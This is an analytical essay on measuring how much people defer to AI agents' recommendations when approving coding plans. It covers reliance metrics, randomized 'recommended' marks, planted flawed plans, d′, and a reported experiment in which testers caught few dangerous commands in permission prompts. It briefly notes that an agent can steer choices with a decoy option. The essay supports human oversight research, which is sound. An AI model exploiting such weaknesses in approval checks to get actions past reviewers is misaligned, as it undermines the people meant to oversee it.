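Ten studies used the traditional view, which depends only on whether the advice was right and whether the final decision was right. Ten used the appropriateness view, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Two used the dominance view, which depends on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The table gives each view's label for the eight possible cases, and the last column shows where the 200 decisions fall.

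| First choice | AI advice | Final choice | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 15 |
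| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 100 |

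Some of the labels are awkward. Under the dominance view, switching from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance", even though the advice is meant to produce such switches.

The approver's over-reliance rate ranges from 15% to 80% depending on how it is calculated. On the traditional view, she over-relied on 32 of the 40 wrong recommendations, or 80%. On the appropriateness view, she did so in 12 of the 20 cases where she had started out right, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides those 12 by all 80 disagreements, which gives 15%. Comparing "over-reliance" across studies therefore requires checking which of these rates the researchers calculated.

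The traditional count is closer to what matters for an approval step, because all 32 wrong plans would go ahead. But it combines two kinds of failure. In 12 cases the recommendation led the approver to abandon a sound choice, and a less prominent mark might have prevented that. In the other 20 she had already made the same mistake, so hiding the recommendation would not have helped. She would have needed better information about the plans, or a colleague who makes different mistakes.

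The reviewed studies also differ greatly from a developer approving an agent's plans. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI system. Most tasks had a fixed right answer and asked people to accept or reject the AI's answer. Researchers have rarely tracked how reliance changes with continued use, although a developer may see hundreds of plans from the same agent. These studies can't show whether the developer would do better than a crowd worker because she knows her own code, or worse because the agent has usually been right before.

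Twenty of the studies used the two-step design. Four used a design that shows the advice from the start, and some of those four also used the two-step design. So researchers largely agree on how to collect the data but not on what to calculate from it.

### Switching at the wrong rate and in the wrong cases

The 200 decisions give conflicting evidence about whether the approver relied on the AI too much or too little. She scored lower than the AI alone, so she would have done better by always following it, which suggests she relied on it too little. Yet she gave up 12 of her 20 right answers when the AI was wrong, which suggests she relied on it too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) trace contradictions like this to a definition of reliance that mixes up how often a person follows the AI with how well she chooses when to follow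 it.

They treat the person as choosing between two recommendations, her own first choice and the AI's. Their reliance level is the probability that she takes the AI's when the two differ, which here is the switching rate. They then compare her score with three others:

- The baseline (R₀) is the better of always keeping the first choice and always following the AI. In the example it is 80%.
- The benchmark (R) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it. If that information always reveals who is right, she wins all 80 disagreements and scores 90%.
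- The constrained benchmark (Rᵐ) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to switch as often as the real person but chooses the best cases for it. She would spend all 57 switches on the 60 cases where the AI is right, and score 88.5%.

With B for the real person's score, the two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

The approver loses 1.5 percentage points by switching at the wrong rate (90 − 88.5) and 12 points by switching in the wrong cases (88.5 − 76.5). As fractions of the 10-point gap between the baseline and the benchmark, these losses are 0.15 and 1.2. They add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline. Her switching rate of 71% is close to the ideal 75%, so nearly all of her loss comes from switching in the wrong cases.

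The approver could gain more than 1.5 points by changing how often she switches. If she had switched in every disagreement, she would have scored 80%, a gain of 3.5 points, without becoming any better at judging plans. The 1.5 points are what an ideal judge would lose by switching at her rate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a measure aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

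The split also depends on what a person could have worked out from the information on the screen. If that information didn't distinguish sound plans from flawed ones, the best strategy would be to follow the AI every time. The benchmark would then be 80%, the same as the baseline, and her 71% would be well short of the ideal rate of 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. For the upper estimate, they assume that the right answer to each case in the data can be worked out from the case itself. For the lower one, they group similar cases and find the best response for each group. They report that their conclusions held under both.

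Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether people and AI could do better together. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions, and the researchers suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions did more harm. Helping people recognise the questions the AI gets wrong would therefore improve their results more than telling them to trust it less, which would barely address the problem.

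Reliance researchers have been slow to adopt the two losses. Schoeffer and colleagues developed a similar separation in parallel, and describe their work as complementing Guo and colleagues'. They score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best accuracy possible for the number of recommendations a person accepts and 0 is the worst. The approver scores 0.35, because 8 of her 23 refusals were correct. If she had refused at random, about 20% would have been correct. Raees and Papangelis cite the framework when they recommend modelling why people rely on AI inappropriately, but neither loss is among the measures they list for the 22 studies. Effort may be one obstacle, since the benchmark requires a model of what the person could have known, while a switching rate requires only one division.

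### Does the first choice change the second?

Asking a developer to choose a plan alone first may affect whether she then switches to the recommended one. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that she may anchor on her first answer, giving it too much weight because it is hers. She may defend the plan she picked, or she may have read the plans more closely than she normally would. In both cases she would switch less than in real use. She could also switch more, if she takes the request to choose again as a hint that her first answer was wrong.

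In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the algorithm's assessment alongside the case, and others gave their own estimate before seeing it and then revised their answer. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the re-analysis, people who estimated first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. So estimating first seems to affect how often people follow the advice, without making them better at telling when to follow it.

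Testers can check for the effect in the same way, by randomly giving some approvers the recommendation at the start and comparing the two groups' final choices. A third group could choose twice without ever seeing a recommendation, because some people change their minds on a second look anyway. Without these groups, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because approvers who abandon sound choices even after working through the plans alone are unlikely to do better when they see the recommendation first.

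The more practical objection is that most approval steps never record a first choice. A company could collect one by hiding the recommendation on one in every twenty sets of plans, asking for a choice, and then revealing the recommendation. It would need to take care that the order of the plans or the enthusiasm of their descriptions didn't give the recommendation away. This method wouldn't work for a request to run a single command, because the approver has nothing to choose from.

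Researchers can also estimate reliance without asking people for a first choice. Tejeda and colleagues built a model that infers how a person uses AI advice from decisions made with the advice already visible, and tested its predictions on people sorting images. The model suits repeated tasks of one type better than varied plans for different systems. Schoeffer and colleagues' quality score doesn't require a first choice either, but researchers need to know which final decisions were right to calculate it.

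### Small cells and missing answers

The most important numbers in the two-step design come from the fewest decisions. The approver's relative self-reliance of 40% is based on 20 decisions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. Her relative AI reliance is based on 60 decisions, and its interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The 15-point gap between her two switching rates has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the data are consistent with an approver who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones. It would take a little over 500 decisions in the same proportions to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

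Relative self-reliance is harder to estimate when the AI system is better. If an agent is right 98% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain about 20 wrong recommendations. If an approver would have decided 60% of those correctly on her own, the testers have 12 cases to estimate from. If they hid the mark on one decision in twenty, they would need 20,000 decisions to get as many.

Pooling the decisions of many approvers gives a steadier average but loses the differences between them. The other remedy is to include more wrong recommendations than would occur naturally. Schemmer and colleagues did this by making the AI wrong on half of the reviews. Participants got no feedback during the main task, which made the high error rate harder to notice, but an approver who works with an agent every day would probably realise that it had suddenly become much worse and stop trusting it. Planting a few errors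 among many real recommendations avoids this but requires more decisions.

Finally, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the two losses can be calculated only when the right answer is known. For plan B's lost address changes, testers can find it by running the plan on a copy of the database and comparing the records. For many other plans, the answer comes months later, or never, because nobody finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. The switching rate and the weight of advice can be calculated without a right answer, so they still apply when the right plan depends on what the owner wants.

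## Randomizing which plan is marked as recommended

The two-step design needs a first choice, which most approval steps don't record. If testers randomize which plan is marked as recommended, they can use final choices alone to measure how much the mark influences people, without needing to know which plan is right.

### Agreement without influence

Suppose 300 developers, each running a shop like the one in the example, see plans A, B and C with the mark on B, and 82% of them pick B. All of those 82% may have preferred B on its merits, or only 60% may have, with the mark swaying more than half of the others. The acceptance rate would be the same either way. A good agent makes the problem worse because it tends to mark the plan most people would have picked anyway.

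The remedy is to randomize the mark, as medical trials randomize treatment. For each developer, a computer marks A, B or C as recommended with equal probability and leaves the text of the plans unchanged. Developers who see B marked differ only by chance from those who see it unmarked, so if they pick B significantly more often, the mark is probably the reason.

The label effect is the share of people who choose a plan when it is marked as recommended minus the share who choose it when it isn't. The hypothetical lottery results below are for 900 developers, with 300 assigned to each position of the mark.

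| Mark on | Picked A | Picked B | Picked C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 (64%) | 81 (27%) | 27 (9%) |
| B | 27 (9%) | 246 (82%) | 27 (9%) |
| C | 27 (9%) | 81 (27%) | 192 (64%) |

Developers pick B 82% of the time when it is marked as recommended and 27% when it isn't, a label effect of 55 percentage points. The effect is the same size for A and C. The developers also have a preference among the plans, since they pick an unmarked B three times as often as an unmarked A, but the mark affects their picks much more.

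### The follower share

A simple model turns these figures into a statement about people. Suppose a share *f* of choices simply follow the mark, and the rest are what they would have been with no mark at all. There are *K* plans, and *S* is how often people choose the marked one. Followers always choose it. Everyone else chooses it only when the lottery happens to mark the plan they wanted, which happens one time in *K*, whatever they wanted. So

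S = f + (1 − f) / K

and solving for *f* gives the follower share:

f = (S − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

In the table, developers chose the marked plan 630 times out of 900, so *S* is 70%. With three plans, *f* is (0.70 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 55%. The developers behaved as if they simply followed the mark in 55% of their choices.

With an equal-chance lottery, the follower share always equals the average label effect across the plans. Each unmarked plan gets on average (1 − S) / (K − 1) of the choices, here 15%, which is 55 percentage points below the marked plan's 70%. The number itself requires only a fair lottery, but saying that these people "simply followed" requires further assumptions.

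The model assumes that the mark either decides a person's choice or has no effect on it. The mark probably also tips people who were nearly undecided, and a developer who lets it settle a close call is behaving quite differently from one who never reads the plans. The model can be tested because it predicts the same label effect for every plan. If the mark added 70 points to A and 20 to C, whether people follow it would have to depend on the plan, which would contradict the model.

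The model also assumes that nobody avoids the marked plan. Suppose 60% of developers follow the mark, 10% distrust the agent and always pick something else, and 30% ignore the mark. Those who ignore it land on the marked plan a third of the time, so *S* is 60% plus 10%, and the formula again gives 55%, which is the share of followers minus half the share of avoiders.

The 55% figure also doesn't show whether 55% of developers always follow the recommendation or all of them follow it 55% of the time. A company would need several decisions from each developer to find out.

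Finally, the approvers must believe the mark means what it usually means. As with planted errors, testers can protect that belief by mixing a few random marks among many real ones, and they should count only the random ones in their results.

The test needs fairly little data. With 90 independent decisions and *S* at 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the follower share runs from about 41% to 69%. Every decision counts towards the estimate, whereas only 20 of the 200 decisions in the two-step example counted towards relative self-reliance.

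### A control group, shuffled positions and plans of known quality

A fuller version of the experiment adds a group that sees no mark. In the example, 60% of that group would pick B and 20% each of the others. This control lets testers estimate the follower share from the agent's real marks, without ever marking a worse plan. If *T* is the share who pick the agent's favourite when they see the mark and *b* the share who pick it when they don't, then

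f = (T − b) / (1 − b)

which is (82 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 55% again. The control can also show whether the mark changes how people read. If developers spend three minutes on unmarked plans and twenty seconds on marked ones, the mark has replaced some reading, even when they end up with the same plan.

A plan's position influences choices separately from the mark, so testers should randomize the order of the plans independently of which one is marked. If the product also preselects a plan, they should separately randomize which plan is preselected.

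The most informative addition is a set of plans whose quality the testers already know. Suppose they include a plan that loses customers' address changes, disclose this in its third paragraph, and find that 8% of people pick it when it is unmarked. If 60% pick it when it is marked, people can evidently see that something is wrong with it, since so few pick it unmarked, but they follow the mark anyway. If only 12% pick it when it is marked, while marking a sound plan raises its share by 50 points, people use the mark to choose among good plans and ignore it when a plan is visibly bad. I would worry much less about this second group, even though its follower share on sound plans is high.

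If people pick the flawed plan as often as the sound ones when no plan is marked, they can't see the flaw, so testers can't use the mark's effect to tell whether people would defer to a recommendation against their own judgment. Randomly marking a flawed plan as recommended overlaps with deliberately recommending a wrong one, but here the testers compare the same plan with and without the mark.

An agent can also influence people in ways that the lottery doesn't affect, for example by offering a weak option that makes the plan it favours look better.

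### Search results in the wrong order

Researchers ran experiments like this on search engines long before AI agents existed. The top place in search results has some of the same effect as a "recommended" mark. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) suggests that people may read a high rank as a sign that the source is trustworthy.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) had Cornell students answer ten questions using Google. A server between the students and Google left the results unchanged for one group, swapped the top two for another, and reversed the whole first page for a third. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked. In the normal and swapped groups, when the top result was the more relevant of the first two, students who clicked only one of them chose the top one 34 times and the second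 twice. When the second was more relevant, they still chose the top one 15 times and the second 9 times. Relevance affected the clicks, but students often chose the top result even when it was less relevant, which the researchers attributed to trust in the search engine.

They recruited only 22 students for this part of the study, and some of these cells are tiny. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, reports the same bias towards higher links, but it has the same design and most of the same researchers, so the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence.

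*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) reports a separate experiment in Dublin that used a copy of Google to show 30 students each list of results in either normal or reversed order. Google's top-ranked result got 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the list and 10% when it was at the bottom. Its tenth-ranked result got 41% at the top and 2% at the bottom. Moving from the bottom to the top therefore added 60 percentage points for the top-ranked result and 39 for the tenth-ranked one. Another group of students, who saw the results in random order, ranked them much as Google had, so people could tell good results from bad ones when they looked.

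Trust isn't the only explanation. Keane and colleagues point out that the same bias appears with plain text lists, and think it more likely that people read downwards and stop at the first result that seems good enough. A developer might likewise pick the first plan because she stopped reading there, not because she deferred to the agent. Moving the "recommended" mark while keeping the plans in the same order would help distinguish the two.

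The size of the effect also varies a lot between groups. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the three-group design in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. When they reversed the page, the best result still got about half of the first clicks despite being at the bottom, compared with 10% in Dublin. Students looked at the reversed page for 37.6 seconds per task and the normal one for 16.5 seconds, and relevance influenced clicks more than position did. Most were studying library and information management or a related subject, which may explain why they were so careful. Because students doing much the same task differed this much, a company shouldn't use the label effect from any of these studies as an estimate for its own users.

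### Giving or withholding the recommendation

When marking a worse plan as recommended would be dangerous, researchers can instead randomize whether people see the recommendation at all. The best-known example is from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A fixed formula, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the person's risk from their criminal record and age, and another set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

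*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. Among the first 1,891 cases, the judge chose the signed promise 74.8% of the time without the scores and 74.4% with them. The researchers concluded that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

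Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalyzed a slightly updated version of the same data. They compared each decision with the recommendation for that case, even when the judge never saw the recommendation.

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when it advised cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
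| Judge required cash bail when it advised release | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge required cash bail more often when the formula advised it and less often when it didn't, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. A company that only compared overall approval rates with and without recommendations could miss this kind of influence.

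The first row also shows how misleading agreement can be. The judge agreed with the scoring formula 75.5% of the time when it was shown, which might look like deference, but agreed 69.9% of the time without seeing it. The control-group formula gives a follower share of about 19%, with a range of roughly 6% to 32% because of the uncertainty in the 5.6-point difference. This is one county and a simple scoring formula, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a coding agent.

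Some of an agent's influence comes from its arguments, not from the "recommended" mark. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with MIT Solve in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation with no explanation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejecting an idea. Written reasons increased their reliance on the AI. Both AI groups did better than people working alone, so the extra agreement was not bad overall.

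If the agent has written favorably about plan B and a lottery moves the "recommended" mark to plan C, the favorable description stays with B, so the measured effect of the label understates how much a normal recommendation sways people. Testers could have the agent write an equally good case for whichever plan the lottery picks, but they would then be measuring the combined effect of the mark and the argument. To separate the two, they would also need a group that sees the mark without the argument.

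A brief search of preprints turned up no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigns the recommended mark among AI-written plans. One may exist, but the label's effect for coding agents seems to be unknown. The nearest recent design is probably *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), in which Koreans divided a pension among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by one of two OpenAI models, and could then revise their choice. Half of the conditions added a written rationale. However, the researchers only presented a portfolio as the AI's recommendation if the model had produced it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned people to judge texts with no AI help, with a recommendation, or in one of three other conditions. This again varies whether people see a recommendation, not which answer is recommended.

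### Proxy advisers and shareholder votes

Sometimes a quirk in the rules randomizes the recommendation. Large investors vote at thousands of company meetings a year, and many pay a proxy adviser to recommend how. In votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011, proposals supported by the biggest adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), got 93.2% of the votes on average, compared with 68.9% for those it opposed. ISS argued that such gaps don't prove influence, since it and its clients may simply judge pay in similar ways. The court data show that people can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it.

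Malenko and Shen (2018) sent the US securities regulator a study, first published in 2016, that avoids this problem. At the time, ISS took a closer look at a company's pay only if its shareholder returns over both one and three years were below its industry's median. Companies just below and just above that cutoff should be nearly identical, but ISS opposed about 25% of the pay proposals just below it and 10% just above.

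In the study's graphs, negative recommendations from ISS are about 20 points more common just below the line than just above it, and shareholder support is about 5 points lower. If the extra negative recommendations cause the whole drop in support, each one lowers support by 5/20 of the vote, or 25 points. A formal estimate from the 403 votes closest to the line gave about the same answer.

The calculation fails if shareholders use the same line themselves. Malenko and Shen tested this with votes from 2012, when ISS had dropped the rule, and found no jump in support at the old line. I find this persuasive for pay votes near the line, but Malenko and Shen warn against extending it to other kinds of vote. Other estimates of ISS's influence differ widely. Choi, Fisch and Kahan, in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, put it at 6% to 10% of votes, and Larcker and Tayan (2024) write that its degree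 "is not established".

The raw gap between supported and opposed proposals was about 24 points, so influence seems to account for nearly all of it in this case. In Dane County, by contrast, most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Someone looking only at the agreement figures could not have distinguished the two cases.

But people can be influenced by a recommendation without rubber-stamping it. An ISS recommendation comes with research, and Choi and colleagues attribute much of its influence to the useful information ISS gathers. The influence was stronger at companies whose shareholders had small or short-lived stakes, which fits the idea that people follow recommendations when checking isn't worth the effort.

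This method could also work for coding agents. If an agent scores its plans and marks the highest as recommended, it will sometimes mark a plan that scored 71 over one that scored 70, and which of the two gets the mark is close to random. A company with enough of these near ties could estimate the label's effect on people's choices from its ordinary logs, without ever marking a lower-scoring plan as recommended.

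### When following the mark is reasonable

In response to Pan and colleagues' study, Techdirt's *In Google We Trust* (2007) argued that the students' trust in Google was neither surprising nor disturbing, because Google is usually a good judge of relevance and checking every result takes time. The same objection applies to any test that moves the "recommended" mark. The approver doesn't know that the mark means nothing on this occasion, so following it may be her best policy.

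Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose exactly one of three plans is sound. On her own, the developer identifies it 60% of the time, and the agent's marks normally identify it 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and when either is wrong, each wrong plan is equally likely to be picked. If she favours A and the mark is on B, the chance that B is sound is 67%, compared with 25% for A and 8% for C. If that is all she knows, she should pick the marked plan every time it differs from her own favourite. Her follower share would then be 100%, even though she was choosing sensibly.

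But like the delegator, who also has good reasons, she would not be a second safeguard. The lottery can show this, though I don't think a high follower share alone is enough to decide whether she is to blame.

Her best policy changes if she can learn something from the plans. Suppose she notices that B copies each record only once. The agent's 80% record is then weak evidence compared with what she has read. A reasonable approver who reads the plans should follow the mark less often as the marked plan gets visibly worse. Plans of known quality are therefore more useful than the average follower share for telling sensible trust from not looking.

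Testers can also tell a random half of the approvers that the marks are random. If those approvers still favor the marked plan, trust in the agent's record can't be the reason. They may be following the mark out of habit, or using it to choose between plans they like equally, in which case they lose nothing by following it.

### Deception and consent

Many of these experiments depend on participants not knowing about the manipulation. Joachims and colleagues told students only that the study was about how people search the web, and when the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected that the search results were altered. The stakes were small, because the worst outcome was a wrong answer to a question about a mountain in New York.

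Other researchers vary the stated source of the advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues in which people got the same advice, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. The two groups responded similarly, which suggests that the stated source mattered little in those tasks. Giving both groups the same advice meant misleading some participants about where it came from.

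Psychologists' ethics codes generally allow deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest design would work, and they expect researchers to explain the deception afterwards. Randomizing the mark is harder to justify with approvers at work than with students, because a misplaced mark could lead to a worse plan running on a real customer database. With three plans, a random mark has a two-in-three chance of landing on one the agent didn't favour.

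Withholding the mark avoids most of this, because nothing on the screen is then false. The Dane County study used this design. The judge always knew whether the scores were there, and Harvard's ethics board approved the study. If the testers want to move the mark, they could randomize only among plans that someone has already checked and found sound, or wait to carry out any plan until the approver has learned about the test and confirmed her choice.

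They could also ask approvers for consent in advance, telling them that the mark will sometimes be missing or random over the next month, without saying when. People who know this will probably read more carefully than usual, so a large label effect would be even more worrying, and a small one might not last after the month ends. I'd still favour this for most companies, because approvers who discover a secret test may stop trusting the agent's marks or the company.

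### Choices with no right answer

The label effect and the follower share don't depend on a right answer, so they suit the part of the database decision that depends on what the shop needs. A large label effect is still worrying there, because if the mark can move 55% of choices between a night of closure and two weeks of paying for two databases, many owners are getting the plan the agent prefers instead of the one they would prefer themselves.

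Testers can check whether the mark overrides preferences by asking owners about their shops before showing any plans. Suppose some owners say they can't close even for a night, which rules out Plan A. If marking A as recommended raises its share among these owners from 3% to 40%, the mark is overriding a need they stated a few minutes earlier. If it raises A's share only among owners who said they didn't mind closing, the mark is influencing a choice they had left open. Testers can also show the same plans again some weeks later with the mark on a different plan, and count how many owners change their choice. A few will change anyway, so this test needs a comparison group for whom the mark stays on the same plan.

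Subjective judgments may be especially open to influence. In the MIT Solve experiment, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found that AI help made screeners more likely to reject ideas, particularly on subjective criteria. They also found that the AI's written reasons swayed subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

Choice blindness experiments test something more basic, namely whether people notice when they get an option they didn't choose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced them in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the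 time, and at most about a quarter counting suspicions they reported later. Those who didn't notice explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had.

In a later study, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. When people read their answers back, 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

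In a version for approvers, the developer could pick plan B and then see a confirmation screen that describes plan C as her choice. If she objects, she knew which plan she had picked and compared it with the screen. This is useful to know because someone who misses the swap would also miss a bug that ran the wrong plan. But she may have remembered only the letter. Putting C's text under B's name would be a harder test, because she would need to remember what B involved.

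Even then, noticing the swap doesn't show that she chose well, or that the mark had no influence. A developer can take the recommended plan without thinking, read its summary while she waits, and notice at once when the summary changes. A careful developer can also miss the swap. She may have weighed the plans properly and then trusted the software to show the right one, as most people would. She may have liked B and C about equally, or noticed the swap but been too polite to contradict an experimenter.

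I would use a swap test to find out whether people know what they are approving, and the label effect to find out whether they approved a plan because it was marked as recommended. Choice blindness is another reason, besides the pilots' false memories, not to take an approver's written explanation as proof that she chose the plan herself.

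## Planting wrong recommendations to see who catches them

Testers can directly check whether the shop's developer would stop a plan that loses her customers' address changes by planting one among the agent's real recommendations and recording whether she approves it. They know the right answer because they built the error themselves. Moving the "recommended" mark shows how far it sways her, but not whether she would catch the error.

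### Building the test

Testers start with a list of errors worth catching, preferably taken from real incidents. They note how much damage each error would do and where the approver could have seen it. A list for plan B might look like this.

| Planted flaw | Damage | Where the approver could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong database | High | In the summary |
| Copies each record only once, losing address changes | High | In the third paragraph |
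| Never compares the two databases after copying | Medium | Only by noticing that a step is missing |
| Copies during the busiest hours | Low | In the summary |

Someone who didn't write the flaws should then try to find them with the same time and information the approver will have. If that person can't find a flaw, the approver's failure to catch it is evidence of a problem with the screen, and only weak evidence about how carefully she reviewed the plan.

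Each flawed plan also needs a sound version that differs only in the flaw, and testers should randomly assign each approver one of the two. Without the sound version, testers can't tell whether an approver caught the flaw or just preferred another plan. Suppose 82% of developers pick plan B when it is sound and 70% pick it when it is flawed. Although 30% rejected the flawed version, 18% rejected the sound one too, so the flaw accounts for only about 12 percentage points of the rejections.

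The testers insert the planted plans at random points in the normal stream of work, in the agent's usual format. They also have to make sure that approving one does no harm. For a single command, the software can change only the text on the screen, so that approving it runs nothing dangerous. For a plan, it can pause the job after approval and restore the sound version. The flawed text should also stay out of the agent's conversation history, since the agent might act on it later.

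Before the test starts, the testers should decide what counts as a catch. A developer who asks "what happens to addresses that change during the copying?" has surely caught the flaw, even if she hasn't clicked "reject", and so has one who edits the plan to fix it. A developer who rejects the plan because she would rather close for the night hasn't caught it. It helps to record each developer's reason, how long she took and which details she opened.

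Afterwards the testers tell the reviewer that the plan was planted, show her the flaw and ask whether she had suspected a test. Telling her soon is better, partly because she may already have warned colleagues about a danger that doesn't exist. If she knows that tests happen, she also needs a rule to treat every suspicious plan as real until someone tells her otherwise. Without it, she might approve a plan with a real flaw, thinking the flaw was planted.

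### Catch rates, false alarm rates and d′

The catch rate and the false alarm rate mean little without each other. A catch rate of 80% is impressive if the person turns down only 5% of sound plans, but it shows no ability to tell bad plans from sound ones if they turn down 80% of all plans.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens, combines the two rates into one measure of skill. In its simplest form, every plan leaves the approver with some degree of suspicion. Her suspicion of sound plans follows a bell curve around a low average, and her suspicion of flawed plans follows a curve of the same width around a higher one. She turns down any plan that makes her more suspicious than some threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

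d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. An approver who catches 80% of wrong plans and turns down 5% of good ones has a d′ of about 2.5. An approver who turns down 30% of both has a d′ of 0, which means she is rubber-stamping for that kind of error, no matter how often she refuses plans.

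d′ measures how well people can tell good plans from bad ones, separately from how willing they are to refuse. Suppose a manager warns the first approver to be more careful, and she starts catching 95% of wrong plans while turning down 20% of good ones. Her d′ is still about 2.5. She has lowered her threshold for refusing without getting any better at spotting flaws, and whether the change is worth it depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a needless refusal. The approver from the 200 decisions earlier, who turned down 20% of wrong recommendations and 9% of right ones, has a d′ of about 0.5.

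Testers should still publish both rates next to d′, because the formula assumes bell curves of equal width and you can't tell from one pair of rates whether that holds. The formula also fails when either rate is 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a refusal and half an approval to the counts behind each rate before calculating.

An average over different kinds of error can also mislead. If an approver catches 9 of 10 plans that name the wrong database and 1 of 10 that lack the comparison step, her overall catch rate is 50%. If the testers had planted four wrong names for every missing step and she had caught each kind at the same rates, it would have been 74%.

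### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026, Anthropic published a planted-error experiment along with Claude Code's acceptance rates. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

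The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 16%. They caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The participants were professional software testers who knew someone was watching them, which should have made them more careful than usual. But the code wasn't theirs, and they were working in a temporary environment. Unlike a developer working on her own project, they would lose nothing if the agent deleted the wrong folder, so some may have seen no reason to object. It is hard to know which influence was stronger.

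A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe prompts. If they refused 13.6% of those too, their d′ was 0. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do, it was about 0.8, and if they refused 1%, about 1.2. Without that rate, the decline over a session is also ambiguous. If false alarms fell from 4% to 0.7% while catches fell from 17% to 5%, d′ would have stayed at about 0.8, and the testers would have become more willing to approve but no worse at recognising danger. Either way, a 5% catch rate lets 19 of 20 dangerous commands through.

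Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by approving everything quickly and so getting through more prompts.

Because each tester got only one planted command, nobody could be on guard after catching an earlier one. But the result describes only the group. It would be the same whether one tester in seven always notices such commands or every tester notices one in seven. In the first case, a company could give its riskiest approvals to the people who notice.

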